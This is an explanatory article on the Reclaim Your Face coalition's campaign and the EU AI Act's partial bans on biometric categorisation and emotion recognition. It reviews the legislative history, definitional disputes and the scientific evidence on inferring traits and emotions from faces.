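# Reclaim Your Face and the AI Act's bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

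## What the campaign asked for beyond a ban on facial recognition

Reclaim Your Face is a coalition of European civil society groups that has campaigned since November 2020 for an EU ban on biometric mass surveillance, by which it means the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of data about people's bodies and behaviour in public places. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, leads the coalition. *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice by the American privacy organisation EPIC, says that twelve groups started the campaign. Membership had grown to 39 organisations by February 2021, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021). By August 2022 it had reached 76, including hacker clubs, football supporters and a trade union federation.

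The coalition is best known for opposing facial recognition in streets and stations, but it and its members also wanted the EU to ban software that infers people's emotions or sorts them by traits such as ethnicity or political opinion. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now partly bans both practices. It prohibits sorting individuals by a short list of sensitive traits and inferring emotions at work and in education.

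### Identification, categorisation and emotion recognition

Software connected to a camera above a shop door can compare each face with a database of known shoplifters and return a name. This is remote biometric identification, which is used to establish who a person is. It can return a name only if the database holds a matching face.

The same footage can feed a program that sorts visitors into groups (woman, about 40, perhaps a presumed ethnicity) so that a screen near the till can show each group a different advert. This sorting is usually called biometric categorisation. Companies already sell such products. *Prohibit remote biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces* (2022), a paper by the international digital rights group Access Now and other coalition members, names two. VisionLabs, in the Netherlands, categorises consumers by appearance to manipulate what they buy, and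 Herta Security, in Spain, offers gender and racial profiling alongside facial recognition.

A third program might judge from a customer's face or walk whether she is bored, pleased or about to steal something. Inferring feelings or intentions in this way is called emotion recognition.

A shop can use software to categorise people and read their moods without identifying them, storing their faces or matching them to any record. Even a strict ban on public facial recognition would still allow this, so the campaign needed separate demands on biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

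### The 2021 proposal and the path to the AI Act

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), responded on 18 June with *Joint Opinion 5/2021*. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and reached a provisional deal that December with the Council, which represents the member states' governments (Biometric Update, *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*). Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 (Kindt, 2025, *EU biometric data regulation*). The Commission issued guidelines on the prohibitions two days later.

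Article 5 of the Commission's proposal listed four prohibited practices. Only one concerned biometrics. It barred police from using live remote identification in public places, with three exceptions. The list did not include emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. For most uses of either, the Commission proposed only a duty in Article 52 to inform the people exposed to the system, with an exception for law enforcement. It classed emotion detection by police, and by migration, asylum and border authorities, as high-risk, which meant that these authorities could use it if the system met requirements such as testing, documentation and human oversight.

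Access Now argued in its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that it was unclear what danger a notice was supposed to remove. It accepted that a label makes some sense for a chatbot, which Article 52 also covers, because the risk is that someone will mistake it for a human being. But a system that guesses a person's political views from her gait does her the same harm whether or not she is told about it. *Recommendations on the Commission's AI Regulation Proposal* (2021), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, another coalition member, lists emotion recognition and biometric categorisation under the heading "Limited risk systems (supposedly)".

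Notices are a little more useful than the argument implies. A shopper who reads one can walk out, and a journalist or regulator who reads one learns that the system exists. But a job applicant can't leave as easily, and an asylum seeker can't leave at all.

### The demands, from petition to amendment

The campaign issued the European Citizens' Initiative of 2021 and the open letter of May 2022 in its own name. Its members wrote most of the other main texts and generally asked for more than the campaign did.

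A European Citizens' Initiative is the official petition by which EU citizens can ask the Commission for a new law. If it gathers one million signatures, with a minimum number in at least seven countries, the Commission must meet the organisers and respond formally, but it need not legislate. The European Commission (2021) registered the coalition's initiative on 7 January 2021. Collection began on 17 February and, after an extension for the pandemic, closed on 1 August 2022. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final count as 78,092, less than 8% of the target, so the Commission did not have to reply. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) points out that the organisers had bought no targeted advertising on social media, whereas all six initiatives that had reached a million signatures had done so.

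The initiative's legal text, which the campaign published in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, covers much more than face matching. In its annex, the organisers asked for an EU ban on using biometrics to identify or profile people, and on collecting or processing data in connection with this, anywhere open to the public, whether on the street or on the internet. Profiling includes sorting people by trait, so the campaign targeted at least some categorisation from the start.

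The organisers criticised emotion recognition but did not ask for a ban on it by name. They wrote that uses which claim to predict emotions or behaviour "have no reliable scientific foundation", and they wanted the Commission to stop funding research on biometric mass surveillance, including work on emotional prediction. The Commission had paid for such work before. Reclaim Your Face's *Use cases* cites iBorderCtrl, a project in Greece that used emotion recognition. The ban the organisers proposed covered public space, so it would not have applied to an employer who ran voice analysis on job candidates in a private office.

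Shortly before the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, Access Now ran a petition with Reclaim Your Face and All Out, an LGBT+ campaign group. They wanted to ban public and private bodies from using automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation anywhere, not only in public places. The settings they had in mind included airport check-in and retail stores. They counted guesses from a person's name as automated recognition, along with guesses from looks, voice and movement, so the ban they wanted went beyond biometrics.

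Then the regulators weighed in. In the Joint Opinion the EDPB, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, made two recommendations that the campaigners would quote for years:

- The EU should ban AI that sorts individuals "from biometrics" by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination. The ban should bind companies as well as public authorities.
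- The use of AI to infer a person's emotions is "highly undesirable and should be prohibited", except in certain well-specified cases, namely for health or research, and with safeguards.

The exception is in paragraph 35 of the opinion but not in the executive summary, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the ban was unqualified.

Access Now backed both recommendations in its August 2021 submission and rejected the exception for health. It accepted that scientists should be free to study emotion, but it opposed using the technology on patients. It considered medicine a particularly sensitive setting and argued that emotion recognition "in its present form does not work", so patients would lose nothing from a ban and would be protected from a pseudoscientific product. Access Now said lawmakers could add an exception if someone later proved that a system worked and did not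 undermine fundamental rights.

This position is coherent, but much of it depends on the empirical claim that no existing system is good enough for any clinical use. The regulators evidently assumed otherwise for at least some patients. They gave no evidence for this in the opinion and only mentioned "patients where emotion recognition is important".

On categorisation, Access Now proposed a ban on any system that used physiological, behavioural or biometric data to infer traits which such data do not fully determine. The traits it listed included gender, race, ethnic origin, political and sexual orientation, mental health and migration status.

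By the spring of 2022, Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were preparing their amendments, and the coalition's texts from those weeks made different demands. On 21 April EDRi called for "red lines" on several uses of AI, including emotion recognition, as Agence Europe reported in *EDRi calls on MEPs to strengthen measures to protect human rights* (2022). On 10 May Reclaim Your Face sent MEPs an open letter backed by 53 organisations, including the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2022). The signatories asked for three specific changes to the draft, all about remote identification: extending the ban to private actors, covering searches of recorded as well as live footage, and deleting the exceptions. They covered everything else in one sentence, which asked MEPs to "put a stop to discriminatory or manipulative forms of biometric categorisation" and "properly address the risks of emotion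 recognition".

An MEP could have met the request on emotions by moving all emotion recognition into the high-risk tier, without banning anything. The phrasing was not a drafting error, since Reclaim Your Face repeated it that month as the last of its five main demands.

Yet in the same month some of the same organisations published amendment papers proposing full bans. EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an index of these papers, includes one for a "comprehensive prohibition on emotion recognition", with a limited exemption for assistive technologies for people with disabilities. Access Now, EDRi and the European Disability Forum led the drafting. The exemption is a retreat from the blanket ban that Access Now had wanted nine months earlier. It also differs from the regulators' exception because it covers aids for disabled people but not health uses in general.

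The companion paper on categorisation, which Access Now drafted with EDRi, ARTICLE 19 and two other members, proposes two prohibitions. The first would have covered all biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces, workplaces (including hiring) and education. It included categorisation even by hair colour, because the drafters thought this could become a proxy for racial profiling. The second would have banned, in any setting, every attempt to infer sensitive or protected traits from people's bodies. The drafters called this practice "AI physiognomy", after the discredited practice of judging character from faces.

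All the lead drafters also signed the open letter, so a split between moderate and radical groups can't explain the difference. The letter probably took a weaker position on emotion recognition because its subject was remote identification and it had to be acceptable to 53 organisations, from Hamburg to Ecuador.

The members continued to call for full bans. European Digital Rights' *Make sure the AI act protects peoples rights* (2023), an April statement to Parliament drafted by 14 organisations, called for a ban on emotion recognition from "physical, physiological, behavioural, as well as biometric data". In July, as the final negotiations began, they again asked for full bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in Amnesty International's *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (2023).

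### The dispute over "biometric data"

The April 2023 demand included a long string of adjectives because a ban covers only what its definitions cover. Access Now had treated the definitions as the first step and the prohibition as the second.

The Commission's proposal defined an emotion recognition system as one that identified or inferred emotions or intentions from people's "biometric data", and it used the same term to define categorisation systems. The definition of biometric data came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. To qualify, data had to both result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.

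Many of the signals that emotion recognition relies on might not meet the identification test. Access Now gave the examples of gait, heart rate and galvanic skin response (the change in the skin's conductance as a person sweats). Unlike a facial template, these do not necessarily single a person out in all circumstances. If the shop's camera judged mood from the way people walk, in footage too coarse to recognise anyone, the vendor could argue that it processed no biometric data. On that argument, the product would not legally be an emotion recognition system, and neither a ban nor even the duty to inform would apply.

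In 2021 Access Now wanted to remove "biometric data" from the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition and refer instead to data about the physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics of individuals or groups. In the 2022 paper, Access Now and its co-drafters instead kept the GDPR term and added a new one, "biometrics-based data", for data outside the GDPR definition. Their examples were software that infers gender from the odour of sweat and software that groups people by skin colour.

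The legislators made a simpler change, cutting the clause about unique identification. Article 3(34) of the final Act defines biometric data as "personal data resulting from specific technical processing" of those same characteristics, "such as facial images or dactyloscopic data" (fingerprints). Kindt explains that the legislators adopted the new definition with emotion recognition and categorisation systems in mind, while the GDPR's narrower one still governs under data protection law. On the wording of the article, the new definition largely closes the gap that Access Now described, because data such as a heartbeat can count as biometric without identifying anyone.

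Recital 14, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, complicates this. Under it, the Act's notion of biometric data "should be interpreted in light of" the GDPR's (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 14 Biometric data*). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, concludes that if the GDPR definition governs, the ban on emotion recognition does not cover systems that cannot identify anyone. The Commission kept the two definitions separate in a footnote to its guidelines, and the think tank complains that it seems to have disregarded the recital in doing so. Czarnocki, a legal scholar, notes that the GDPR definition is itself ambiguous and had already led to diverging interpretations.

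The Commission probably has the stronger argument. The legislators removed one clause from an otherwise identical sentence, and a court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to restore words that the legislators took out. Recital 14 also provides that biometric data can be used to categorise people and recognise their emotions, as well as to identify them. However, the guidelines don't bind courts, so a vendor with a gait-based product could still contest this reading.

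Two smaller gaps remain whichever definition prevails. The data must still be personal data, which in EU law means data about an identifiable person, so a shop that scored the mood of a crowd and kept nothing about any individual might not be covered. Access Now also asked for groups to be covered, without success. The final definition of an emotion recognition system, in Article 3(39), covers the emotions or intentions of "natural persons", which Future of Privacy Forum interprets as excluding groups.

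## Sorting people by ethnicity, gender or political opinion: the argument and the law

Campaigners make three claims in arguing for a ban on biometric categorisation. The first is that software cannot read traits such as political opinion or sexual orientation from a body. The second is that software sold for this purpose revives physiognomy and denies people the freedom to change their minds. The third is that sorting people by protected traits enables discrimination even when the software is accurate. Campaigners usually made these claims together, but any one could be wrong while the others hold, and the first, a scientific claim, is the easiest to test against evidence.

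### Kosinski's studies of faces

In its 2021 submission, Access Now treated the scientific question largely as a dispute with Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. It assumed that the Commission had his work in mind when drafting a definition of categorisation systems that included "sexual or political orientation". It also quoted a trade body, the International Biometrics + Identity Association, which holds that nobody can infer sexual orientation or criminal inclinations from "a mathematical template of the face".

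For a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Wang and Kosinski collected photographs of white Americans from dating profiles and Facebook. A neural network built to recognise celebrities turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simpler statistical model used those numbers to predict whether the person was gay or straight. Given one photograph of each person, the model scored 81% for men and 71% for women, as Leuner reports in *A Replication Study* (2019). Given five, it scored 91% and 83%. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

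These percentages measure how well the model ranks pairs of people, not how often it is right about a given person. If one gay man and one straight man are drawn at random, the model has an 81% chance of ranking them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Statisticians call this measure the area under the curve (AUC).

Wang and Kosinski thought the cause was partly biological. They cited a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. They also noted that their classifier scored 75% for men and 63% for women using only the outline of the face, which is harder to change than facial hair or glasses.

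Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had another explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 questions about grooming and habits. Straight women were more likely than gay women to wear makeup, gay respondents were more likely to wear glasses, and straight men were more likely to have heavy facial hair. The answers to eight yes/no questions separated gay from straight women with a score of 70%, almost as high as the score Wang and Kosinski's model achieved from a photograph. A camera held low also makes the chin look bigger and the nose shorter, so measurements of face shape may partly reflect how someone takes a selfie.

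Kosinski and Wang respond in *Author Note* that two teams have replicated the study with independent data. One of these replications, Leuner's master's thesis, supports them only partly. He used 20,910 dating photographs, without limiting race or country, and scored 68% for men and 77% for women. He then reduced each picture to a grid of 25 coloured squares, which removed the shape of every facial feature. A model trained on the squares still scored 63% and 72%, so most of the advantage over guessing did not require a recognisable face.

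Leuner's other tests went against the critics. Head pose did not correlate with orientation in his data, and the models still worked when he controlled for glasses and facial hair. But all the straight people's photographs came from one dating site, while about nine in ten of the gay people's photographs he downloaded came from two sites for gay users only. A model could do well by detecting differences between the sites, such as lighting or image quality. Leuner leaves open how much of the signal comes from facial shape and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

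The work on politics followed a similar course. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, again from Facebook and dating sites. The algorithm correctly classified 72% of liberal-conservative pairs, against 55% for human judges and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire. Accuracy fell only to 69% when he controlled for age, gender and ethnicity. However, people had chosen these photographs themselves, and a later study, *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, pointed out that researchers still had to confirm that the predictive information came from the face and not from something else in the picture.

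In 2024 Kosinski, Wang and Poruz Khambatta tried to remove many of the confounds that critics had named. The correlation between predicted and actual politics was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, software this accurate would correctly pick the more conservative of two random people roughly 57% of the time. The earlier 72% came from the easier task of telling a liberal from a conservative, but the controlled result is still weak. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, the software relied almost entirely on the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lip and edge of the jaw, the parts of a face whose proportions change most when the head tilts forward.

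Several models have predicted such traits from faces better than chance, so the claim that nobody can do this is too strong, and Access Now was wrong to dismiss the research as "ridiculous". But nobody has shown that the signal is mainly biological, or that it is strong enough to establish any one person's beliefs or sexual orientation. The weaker claim that software cannot reliably infer these traits for individuals is still defensible.

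The cause of the signal also matters less to the people it could identify than to psychologists, because a government hunting for gay men could use a fashion in glasses as easily as the shape of a jaw. Kosinski presents his findings as a warning about privacy, and if he is right about the accuracy, lawmakers have more reason to intervene.

### What such a test would do in a crowd

A test can score well and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a test is right 81% of the time, both for people who have a trait and for people who don't. (Wang and Kosinski's 81% is a different measure, which describes pairs.) Someone applies the test to 10,000 people, of whom 500 have the trait.

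- Of the 500 people with the trait, the test flags 81%, or 405, and misses 95.
- Of the 9,500 people without it, the test wrongly flags 19%, or 1,805.

That makes 2,210 people flagged, of whom only 405, or about 18%, have the trait. Gelman and colleagues raised this objection against Wang and Kosinski, and Leuner notes that they wanted such software to have a third answer for uncertain cases.

An operator could also require a higher score before flagging anyone, which would reduce the false flags but miss more people. A list that is 18% correct could still be useful to a persecutor, since picking people at random would give 5%. When Leuner wrote, at least eight countries could punish homosexual acts with death, and both the 405 people flagged correctly and the 1,805 flagged wrongly would be in danger there.

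### Physiognomy and the freedom to change one's mind

Access Now traced Kosinski's work back to phrenology and physiognomy, whose practitioners ranked people by their noses and skulls. Leuner gives the example of zoologists at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, who measured the bodies of 133 "coloured" men in 1937. Their work contributed to the recognition of a separate racial group under apartheid law. Roma rights organisations see the software now on sale as a continuation of past racist profiling, according to Access Now's *Joint civil society amendments to the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the fuller version of the coalition members' paper on categorisation.

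This history is a good reason to distrust anyone selling character readings, but it can't show whether a particular correlation exists. Access Now made a more interesting argument, about freedom, in 2021. "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face," it wrote, and inferred that anyone who claims to read politics from a face denies that people can think freely.

This goes too far as a criticism of the research. A correlation between faces and votes doesn't mean that faces determine votes, just as a correlation between postcodes and votes doesn't mean that moving house would change anyone's vote. If the software detects grooming or head tilt, it is using features that people can change.

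The argument works better against the people who would use the software. If a party uses it to build a mailing list, a woman who leaves the party after twenty years will still get the same score, because the score depends on her face and not on anything she says or does. Freedom of thought also includes keeping one's opinions private, which a correct prediction prevents her from doing. A wrong prediction attributes to her an opinion she doesn't hold.

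### Discrimination without error

Suppose a shop's cameras alert a guard whenever a Roma customer comes in. The more accurate the alerts are, the more Roma customers the guard will follow, so evidence about accuracy does not weaken the campaigners' claim about discrimination. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a ban on AI that sorts individuals on prohibited discriminatory grounds. The same concern appears in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which give the example of a business that denies someone a service because it considers her to be of a certain race.

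A ban on sorting software is useful even where EU law already forbids this discrimination, because it lets a regulator act before anyone has to prove that discrimination happened. That is hard to prove, since a customer who sees one advert or price rarely knows what other customers saw, and may never suspect that a camera sorted her.

However, the argument does not support banning all sorting. A company has to know which applicants are black to check whether its hiring software rejects them more often than others.

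### Automated gender recognition

Unlike political opinion, most people's gender is visible to strangers, and software can often identify it correctly. The harm falls mainly on the people the software misclassifies. Oded (2021), in *EU prompted to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation*, interviewed Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher whose work inspired the joint petition on the subject. Keyes began studying gender classifiers after seeing colleagues use them for research that left out the people the software could not recognise.

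Keyes's best example is a well-meant discount. On International Women's Day in 2019, the Berlin metro sold women tickets at 21% off, and its machines used gender recognition to decide who qualified. Women the software did not recognise as female had to ask staff for help. For a trans woman, that meant the machine failing to recognise her as a woman and then having to discuss her gender with an official.

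Other uses can do more damage. Some identity checks first guess a person's gender to reduce the number of faces they have to search. If the guess is wrong, the system searches the wrong half of the database and reports no match. At a border, a traveller may not know why the machine rejected her and may have little chance to appeal. Keyes also objected to billboards that show cars to men and dresses to women, arguing that many small insults add up.

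Keyes described cases and mechanisms rather than error rates, so the examples show how a mistake hurts someone but not how often mistakes happen. For non-binary people, the error rate is clear without measurement, because software that can only output "male" or "female" is wrong about them every time, and better training data will not change that.

### Reasons to allow some sorting

Bias testing is the most direct challenge to a complete ban because it serves the same goal as the campaign. Developers may need to label faces by ethnicity to check whether a training set contains too few people from one group. The European Commission gives the example of labelling data to prevent hiring software from inviting fewer members of an ethnic group to interviews. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments to the Act extended the legal basis for this use of sensitive data beyond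 high-risk systems, where strictly necessary.

Police can also use biometric categorisation to search seized material. Investigators with thousands of images of child abuse can filter them by a victim's age, gender, eye colour or scars, and link cases. They can do the same with an abuser's hands, using finger length or tattoos. The benefit is large, and the software does not scan passers-by.

Age checks are a harder case because a camera that estimates age could let a shop refuse to sell alcohol to a child without copying anyone's passport. It would also scan every adult who came to the till. The campaigners' proposed ban on all biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces would have prohibited such cameras in shops.

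Lawmakers could have made an exception for each of these uses without allowing billboards that infer the gender of people walking past.

### From the demand to Article 5(1)(g)

Parliament's position of June 2023 came close to what the campaigners wanted. The text, published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), would have banned systems that sort people by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". A recital listed about nine traits, plus every ground of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter and the sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR. Parliament also adopted a version of the campaigners' wider definition of data, which did not require the data to identify anyone. The ban exempted only approved therapeutic uses to which the patient or a guardian had consented.

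The final negotiations produced a closed list. The table compares it with the Access Now paper, which named 13 categories, and with Parliament's text. "By reference" means that Parliament covered the trait through the Charter or the GDPR without naming it.

| Trait | Campaigners' paper | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 5(1)(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Named | Named | Covered |
| Ethnic origin | Named | Named | Not named |
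| Political opinions | Named | Named | Covered |
| Religious or philosophical beliefs | Named | Religion named | Covered |
| Trade union membership | Named | By reference | Covered |
| Sexual orientation | Named | Named | Covered, with "sex life" |
| Gender and gender identity | Named | Named | Not covered |
| Disability | Named | Named | Not covered |
| Migration or citizenship status | Named | Named | Not covered |
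| Language, social origin, national minority | Named | By reference | Not covered |
| Health | Not named | By reference | Not covered |
| Age | Not named | By reference | Not covered |

Negotiators appear to have moved from the traits that discrimination law protects to those that data protection law treats as sensitive. The final list closely follows Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not include gender or age, but it omits health and genetic data and shortens "racial or ethnic origin" to "race". A court may well treat ethnicity as part of race, but the Act does not make this explicit. However, Parliament's broader wording, read literally, would have banned age estimation from faces almost everywhere.

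### How the ban works

Article 5(1)(g) applies to companies and public authorities, whether they sell a system or use it. A practice is illegal only if it meets all five of these conditions: someone markets, deploys or uses an AI system; it is a biometric categorisation system; it categorises people individually; it does so from their biometric data; and the aim is to deduce or infer one of the listed traits.

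The European Commission's examples of banned products include a system that "claims to be capable" of deducing race from a voice and another that claims to be capable of deducing religion from tattoos or faces. A vendor therefore can't avoid the ban by admitting that the product doesn't work, and a regulator doesn't have to decide whether Kosinski was right.

The condition about individuals excludes software that categorises a whole group without analysing its members. Software that counts a shop's customers by type still meets the condition, because the Commission regards estimating each visitor's age, gender or ethnicity as individual categorisation. If the software labels a visitor as a woman of about 40 and estimates her race, only the estimate of race can fall under the ban.

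Other limits are harder to defend. The Commission does not count sorting by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses, as biometric categorisation, yet a headscarf is a far better clue to someone's religion than the shape of her face. The campaigners had criticised Cogniware, a Czech company that they said supplied police with software to judge people by what they wear. The Commission would also permit a system that sorts people by skin colour, although skin colour is an obvious proxy for race. The ban therefore covers the pseudoscience but omits some of the sorting most likely to support discrimination. The guidelines would not prevent a court from finding that a shop sorting customers by skin colour was really inferring race.

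The Act's definition of biometric categorisation also excludes features that are both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The Commission gives as examples filters that let shoppers see a product on their own faces or let users of a social network alter their pictures. A platform that guessed users' politics from their photographs to target political messages would not qualify for the exclusion, because the guess might be ancillary to the advertising but would not be technically necessary.

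The exception for datasets is potentially much wider. The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", which protects bias testing, nor the "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, the second phrase could allow police to sort people by race, even in real time. A recital suggests a narrower meaning, since it refers to lawfully acquired datasets and gives hair and eye colour as examples. The Commission also interprets the exception as one for datasets. But even then, police who had lawfully recorded a demonstration could argue that they may label the faces by ethnicity afterwards. The Commission's policing examples all concern child abuse material, so they do not settle whether this would be allowed.

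### Systems outside the ban

EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) criticises the ban for leaving out gender, health and disability, but other rules may still apply. Annex III of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), classifies as high-risk any permitted system for categorising people by "sensitive or protected attributes". Gender is a protected attribute in discrimination law, but the European Commission describes this category by reference to the traits protected under Article 9 of the GDPR, which include health but not gender or age.

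The difference matters for the billboard that shows dresses to women. If gender counts, its maker must meet duties such as those on data quality and documentation. Under the 2026 amendments these apply only from 2 December 2027, and a system already on the market by then is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, as Orrick explains. If gender doesn't count, the main duty left in the Act is to inform the people exposed, and police are exempt from it. The Commission proposed this duty in 2021, and the campaigners rejected it.

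## The scientific and rights case against emotion recognition

Emotion recognition is hard to test, and its results are hard to dispute, because nobody has direct access to what another person feels. If software labels a woman as angry in a meeting, she can only deny it, whereas she could usually prove that it had guessed her gender wrongly.

Campaigners argued that emotion recognition does not work and that using it would be wrong even if it did. They often did not separate the two objections, although improving the software could resolve only the first.

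### From a face to a label

A typical emotion recognition system works in three steps, according to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), a submission to the Dutch data protection authority. A camera, microphone or wearable device first records the person. Software then extracts features from the recording, such as the position of the eyebrows, the width of the eyes, the pitch of the voice or the heart rate. Finally, it compares those features with a large set of examples already labelled by emotion and gives the person the label that fits best.

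The labels for faces usually come from people looking at pictures. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) describes two widely used collections, AffectNet and RAF-DB, whose creators gathered photographs from the internet. Annotators sorted about 300,000 AffectNet images into eight categories, including happy, afraid and neutral. The basic version of RAF-DB gives each face the label its annotators chose most often.

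Developers then measure accuracy against the same kind of label. Khan and Stinson list a score of 89% for a leading model on RAF-DB and 66% for one on AffectNet. These scores measure how often the software agreed with the annotators. Suppose a furious waiter smiles at a customer who is insulting him. If the annotators and the software both label his photograph "happy", the test counts the software's answer as correct.

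A developer could ask the waiter how he felt, which would be a better test but still imperfect, because people misjudge or hide their feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) also found no physical measurement, alone or in combination, that reliably tells one emotion from another. In anger, for example, the skin's conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

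### Ekman's theory and the evidence from faces

Many emotion recognition products rely on the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, according to The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*. Ekman proposed that people everywhere share six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) and that each has its own facial expression. He also helped create a system for coding facial movements. The system describes only visible movements, but people who label pictures sometimes translate its codes into emotions, counting raised cheeks and upturned lip corners together as happiness. The theory is convenient for software companies because it gives them a short list of emotions and an expression to look for with each.

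Ekman's followers accept that people suppress expressions and that cultures have different rules about showing them, but they hold that each emotion has a core expression underneath. Ekman has been scathing about the products. Access Now quotes him as saying that most of what he had seen was "what I would call pseudoscience".

Campaigners relied most on the 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and four co-authors. The review was not meant as a verdict on Ekman's theory. Barrett and her colleagues asked whether the evidence was good enough for the way companies, courts and security agencies were using it. They concentrated on the six basic emotions and covered adults in industrialised and remote societies, infants, and people born blind. They applied three main tests:

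- **Reliability:** when people feel an emotion, how often do they make the expected face?
- **Specificity:** do they make that face only when they feel that emotion?
- **Generalisability:** do the results hold across cultures and outside the laboratory?

For the first two tests, they counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence and rates of 20% to 39% as weak.

The evidence that emotion recognition is reliable was weak. Barrett and colleagues drew on a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% for individual emotions. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Software that looked for scowls would therefore miss anger about three-quarters of the time.

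Smiles are not a much more reliable sign of emotion. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight gave the cheek-raising smile that is supposed to show real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

Specificity matters more to someone the software has labelled angry, but most studies did not report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. This omission is serious. Suppose a call-centre worker is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments in her week. If she scowls in a quarter of those 100, she produces 25 angry scowls. If she also scowls in 10% of the other 1,900, because she is concentrating or the screen is too bright, she produces 190 more. Only 25 of her 215 scowls, or about 12%, would mean anger.

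How far people seem to agree on the emotion in a face depends heavily on how researchers ask. People who choose from a short list of emotion words tend to pick the expected one, partly because the list leaves out answers such as "determined" or "puzzled". They agree less when they can answer freely. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman's theory links to fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that also found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces.

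Context can change how people read a face, even within one culture. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a close-up of a woman's face that takes on a different emotional meaning once the reader learns that she is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open. Even actors, whose job is to make feelings visible, vary a good deal in how they express the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

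Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. They concluded that the link was still too weak to justify judging what a person feels from her face, which undermines the case for cameras that score job applicants. Campaigners sometimes overstated the review. EPIC's summary is "Put simply, it doesn't work," and Marda and Jakubowska, writing for ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, say that the experts found "no reliable relationship" between expressions and inner states.

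### Racial bias

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial products, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on 400 official portraits of NBA basketball players from the 2016–17 season. Rhue chose these portraits because the players were similar in age, clothing and fitness, and all were men looking at the camera.

Rhue wrote in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test* that, on average, Face++ rated Black players' faces twice as angry as white players' faces, and Microsoft's product rated them three times as contemptuous. She compared two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them almost identical smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13% angry.

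With Face++, the gap remained when Rhue compared players who smiled equally, whereas with Microsoft's product it appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. A Black job applicant could therefore escape the bias in Microsoft's product by smiling broadly throughout an interview, a burden that white applicants would not have.

Rhue did not know what any player felt, so her study measures unequal treatment, not accuracy. It also covers only men, one type of photograph and two products as they stood in 2018. But Khan and Stinson found a similar pattern seven years later with different software. They tested two classifiers, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, with a more varied set of faces and examined a sample of the results. Among white people whom the classifiers labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4% were visibly smiling. The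 share was 33% for Black people, 35.6% for East Asian people and 37.7% for Southeast Asian people.

These classifiers are supposed to treat a smile as a sign of happiness, so the results are errors by the software's own standard, even though a smile does not prove that someone is happy. The comparison assumes that people in each group smiled about equally often in the test photographs. If they did not, some of the gap could have another cause.

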